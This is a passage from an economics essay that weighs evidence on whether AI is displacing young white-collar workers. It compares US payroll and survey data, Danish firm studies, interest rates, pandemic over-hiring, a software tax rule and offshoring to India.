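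The two sources are much closer for professional, information and financial services, the industries that matter most for Baldwin's argument. The gap there was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. They differ for education, health and public administration, where young people's employment in the survey grew about 25 points *faster* in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed. Changes to the survey's population estimates may account for about half of that.

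This difference between industries is hard to explain if AI alone caused the decline. A clerk at a hospital does much the same work as a clerk at an insurance company, so AI should reduce the demand for both. Hospitals and government offices may be adopting AI more slowly, or part of the decline may be due to something that mainly affected private business, such as the end of the hiring boom.

Graduates do most of the highly exposed work and make up at most 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth, which makes the effects of exposure and education hard to separate. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for each occupation's share of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers fell from 18 points to nine. When they also accounted for interest rates and home working, the gap was eight points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

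It isn't clear which estimate to prefer. If something other than AI has hurt graduates, the smaller estimate, which accounts for education, is better. But if AI hurts graduates because it does what universities teach, accounting for education removes part of the effect we want to measure. Research by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, summarised in All4Ed (2026), gives some support to the first possibility. It found that the rate at which young graduates find jobs has been falling for decades, since long before the pandemic or AI. However, young people's employment fell in the most exposed jobs even where few workers have degrees, which is evidence against that possibility.

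### Firms that adopted AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) used the CVs of 62 million US workers at 285,000 firms to test whether the firms that use AI are the ones hiring fewer beginners, which comparisons between occupations can't show. It classified a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build generative AI into its operations. After adoption, junior employment fell sharply compared with firms that hadn't adopted, but senior employment did not. The May 2026 edition extended the data to 65 million workers and set out two ways AI could reduce demand for juniors: by taking over their tasks, and by letting a firm produce the same output with fewer people.

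But firms don't adopt AI at random. A company that advertises for an AI integrator has usually decided to reorganise, and might have cut junior hiring anyway. It may also have hired too many people in 2021.

Danish data give the opposite result. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay, hours and jobs. The survey covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks, lawyers and software developers. Workers who used chatbots had the same changes in earnings and hours as comparable workers who didn't, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had the same changes in employment as those that didn't.

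Young Danes, like young Americans, have lost ground in several exposed occupations. Between October 2022 and December 2024, the early-career share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points from roughly 8%. But it fell just as much at workplaces that didn't encourage AI use. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that such encouragement could account for at most 0.14 points of the fall, or less than a quarter.

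The Danish and American results probably differ partly because the studies define adoption differently. Telling staff they may use ChatGPT is a much smaller change than hiring someone to redesign the firm's operations around AI. The Danish study also lacked a comparison group without AI, since about 40% of workers had used chatbots even at workplaces that did nothing to promote them. This would make any effect harder to find, although Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect at workplaces that combined encouragement with training and a company chatbot, where 28% of workers used one every day.

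Comparing firms also misses harm that AI causes to all of them. If an accountancy firm that doesn't use AI loses clients to one that does, or stops recruiting because it expects to need fewer people in two years, the comparison may show no effect of adoption even though AI caused the fall in hiring.

The Danish results support Baldwin's 2024 conjecture that offices would fill any time they saved with other work. About 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks. At workplaces that promoted AI, about 17% of users had taken on completely new tasks, such as checking what AI produced. Baldwin's admiration for Danish labour policy is less relevant. That policy helps people after they lose their jobs, and these workplaces weren't losing jobs to AI.

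The Danish records end in December 2024, when AI agents could do far less than they can now. The study is good evidence that two years of chatbots did not displace many Danish workers, but it does not cover the effects of agents in 2026. Some evidence from other countries also differs from the Danish result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a British study in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for junior jobs.

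### Why unemployment has barely changed

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned a year earlier that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. According to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026), McCrory pointed out that unemployment was only 4.2% in June 2026. It had not risen more among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates than among people in less exposed jobs. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the next year.

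This is strong evidence that AI hasn't put large numbers of established workers out of work. It is weaker evidence about beginners, because official surveys classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate looking for her first programming job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer.

Suppose an insurance company usually hires 20 graduates a year to replace 20 people who leave, but this year hires only ten. It cuts ten jobs without laying anyone off. Of the ten graduates it would have hired, six find other work, perhaps in a shop or a hospital, two go back to university and two keep looking, so unemployment rises by only two. None of the ten can name the company in an unemployment insurance claim, because they never worked there.

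The ADP data are consistent with this. The decline in exposed jobs reduced total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds by about six percentage points, but growth in less exposed jobs offset most of that, so total employment fell by about 2%. Many young people who would once have started in exposed office jobs have probably started in other kinds of work, though these totals don't show whether the new jobs pay as well or use their degrees.

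Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the official US labour survey to examine unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 from June to August 2026, the months when new graduates usually have the most trouble finding work. Their unemployment rate was not significantly higher than in earlier summers, and had not risen significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, whom the official rate leaves out, added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not reveal a significant rise in 2026.

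These results make a large, undetected rise in joblessness among graduates unlikely, but a graduate who works in a café counts as employed under both measures.

California may be an exception to the lack of layoffs. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) follows AI-related job losses through unemployment insurance claims. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, this research found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. California has an unusually large technology industry, so any rise in layoffs there could be an early sign of what will happen elsewhere or the result of a local slump.

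### The pace of earlier technologies

Baldwin's argument depends on displacement being unusually fast. The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, compared the pace of change in the mix of US occupations since ChatGPT's release with the pace when computers and the internet spread.

One simple measure of change in the mix of occupations is how many people would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. If 100 workers include 20 clerks and ten nurses, and a few years later include 15 of each, five people would have to switch back. Mass displacement of office workers should make this number rise quickly.

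Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of US occupations was changing only slightly faster than in the past, and that this had begun before AI was widespread at work. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explained that large-scale automation should have reduced employment in the jobs most at risk, but the first 33 months of data showed broad stability. In June 2026, Kelly's *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* (2026) reported that the lab still considered AI's effect similar to that of the early internet. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reported that people in jobs highly exposed to AI weren't staying unemployed for longer either.

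So far, this counts against Baldwin's claim about speed. If AI were displacing office workers much faster than earlier technologies displaced people, the mix of occupations should by now have changed clearly more than it had at the same stage of the internet's spread.

The comparison can miss changes within an occupation, though. If firms replaced half their junior accountants with senior ones, the number of accountants would stay the same. The early years of a technology are also a poor guide to its eventual effect. Computers reduced routine work over decades, and data from the first four years would have shown little of that decline. The comparison also starts with the release of a chatbot, but AI agents that can finish a day's work are much more recent.

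### Interest rates, over-hiring and a tax rule

A popular chart, which Lodefalk (2026) describes, shows US share prices rising by more than 70% after November 2022 while job openings fell by more than 30%. Expensive borrowing makes firms hire less, and the Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. The chart therefore doesn't by itself show that companies no longer need workers to grow, though many people read it that way.

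Interest rates don't explain the gap among young workers very well. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for each occupation's sensitivity, the 18-point gap did not change. But their measure comes from earlier rate rises that mainly affected industries producing goods, so it may understate how much the 2022 rises hurt technology and finance. The gap kept growing after rates had stabilised and begun to fall, which is a better argument against the interest-rate explanation.

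Over-hiring during the pandemic explains more. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, as knowledge workers kept their jobs while restaurants and shops closed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022. The other 17 points came afterwards, so a simple return to normal does not explain them.

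Hiring could have fallen below its normal level after the boom, since a company that hired three years' worth of programmers in one year may recruit very few for several years. But that explanation becomes less convincing as time passes. Most people aged 22 to 25 in mid-2026 were still at university or school during the boom, so they were not among those the companies over-hired. It is unclear why those companies still haven't resumed hiring people of that age.

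A change in US tax law affected programmers in particular. From 2022, companies could no longer deduct the whole cost of developing software in the year they incurred it. A firm with $1 million of revenue that paid its American programmers $1 million used to have no taxable profit. Under the new rule, it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it had a taxable profit of $900,000 and owed $189,000 at a tax rate of 21%, even though it had only broken even. This gave start-ups with little cash a reason to hire fewer programmers.

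The rule can't explain the wider pattern, because the gap among young workers was essentially the same when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded computer occupations. Congress also restored the immediate deduction for work done in the US in July 2025, and the gap has widened since. The rule may still explain part of the earlier fall in programming jobs. It probably didn't push much of that work abroad, because companies had to spread the cost of programmers abroad over 15 years, compared with five for those in the US.

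Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, saw mounting evidence in September that the US labour market's recovery was regaining momentum. This should make it easier to tell whether weak demand was the main problem, because if it was, hiring of young people in exposed jobs should recover too.

### Home working and jobs sent abroad

Researchers have paid much less attention to offshoring, the other half of Baldwin's argument. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested it only indirectly, using Dingel and Neiman's list of jobs that people can do from home. The gap among young workers also existed in jobs not on the list, so they concluded that home working and outsourcing were not the only causes.

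That is a weak test of offshoring. The exposed jobs that supposedly can't be done from home include bookkeeping and auditing clerks, and Blinder put bookkeepers in his most offshorable category. The group also includes bank tellers and receptionists, whose work is much harder to send abroad, and a result for the whole group can't show which jobs account for the gap.

The patterns that help distinguish AI from a slump do little to distinguish it from offshoring. Firms can more easily offshore tasks they can fully specify, which are often the tasks they give to beginners and the ones people hand over to Claude. A company that moved its simplest work to Hyderabad would therefore hire fewer young Americans and keep its experienced staff, just as it would if it gave that work to AI.

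According to the earlier figures, US imports of services from India rose by about $7 billion between 2024 and 2025. At $30,000 a worker, that would pay for nearly 240,000 people, although rising prices and data revisions may account for some of the increase, and not all of those people do work that Americans used to do. India's largest IT companies also hired tens of thousands of graduates in 2026 while the rest of their workforce shrank, the reverse of what happened at the US firms in the ADP data. This hiring suggests that AI isn't making beginners useless everywhere.

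Home working could hurt young people even if no job left the country, because beginners learn less when their colleagues aren't in the room. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment among graduates in summer 2026 was related to how much remote work their occupations offered. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that home working explained little of the gap in the ADP data, but they acknowledge that other researchers, using online profiles and job adverts, reached the opposite conclusion. Either result is compatible with some offshoring, since the jobs people do remotely in Ohio are often the easiest to give to someone in Manila.

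### Three explanations for 20 missing programmers

Suppose an American software company employed 100 junior programmers at home and 50 in India in 2022, and now has only 80 at home. Each of the three main explanations would leave different traces elsewhere in the company:

| Hypothetical company | Juniors at home | Juniors in India | Seniors at home | Software delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 2022 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 300 projects |
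| Now, if AI does the work | 80 | 40 | 100 | 300 projects |
| Now, if the work moved abroad | 80 | 70 or more | 100 | 300 projects |
| Now, if demand is weak | 80 | 40 | 80 | 240 projects |

A US payroll record contains only the first and third columns. These distinguish weak demand from the other two explanations, but the rows for AI and offshoring are identical in both columns. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how many people the same company employs in India. ADP anonymizes its clients, so nobody can link them to their foreign offices or AI spending.

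CV data could help researchers tell whether AI or offshoring is reducing white-collar employment. Revelio Labs already estimates call-centre employment in many countries from online profiles, so researchers could track a company's junior staff in both Chicago and Hyderabad. They would also need records of the company's AI spending and output. If its Indian staff shrank while its output held steady, AI would be the most likely cause. Offshoring would be the most likely reason for American job losses if the company's Indian staff grew by about as much as its American staff fell.

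The explanations can overlap. The company might give AI tools to its Indian programmers and find that they can now do work it had always kept in Chicago, as Baldwin predicts. Its Indian staff and its AI spending would then both rise, and neither AI nor offshoring alone would explain the 20 lost jobs. Weak demand can also prompt a company to look for savings it had ignored in better years.

### Entrants and established workers

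By December 2026, there was good evidence against mass displacement of established white-collar workers in the US. The fall of 700,000 jobs since April 2023 is about 2% of the white-collar total, or roughly 0.6% a year. In the earlier hypothetical example, trouble came when 6% of office workers lost their jobs each year, about ten times that rate. The net figure could be small because new jobs offset many losses, but the low unemployment rate in exposed occupations makes this unlikely.

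The 19% shortfall among young people trying to enter those occupations, by contrast, built up over about three and a half years. That is more than five percentage points a year, close to the fast rate in the example. The shortfall is well established in US professional, information and financial services, where payroll records and the national survey both show it, but its size in the whole economy is uncertain. AI is probably one of the causes, because the losses closely follow the tasks that people hand over to it, but no study has yet measured its share or properly compared its effect with that of offshoring.

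That makes the change much narrower than the one Baldwin described, and less likely to produce the backlash he feared. Office workers who lose their jobs together know what happened and can organise, but a graduate who gets no reply to an application can't tell whether the employer used AI instead, hired someone in Hyderabad or left the job unfilled.
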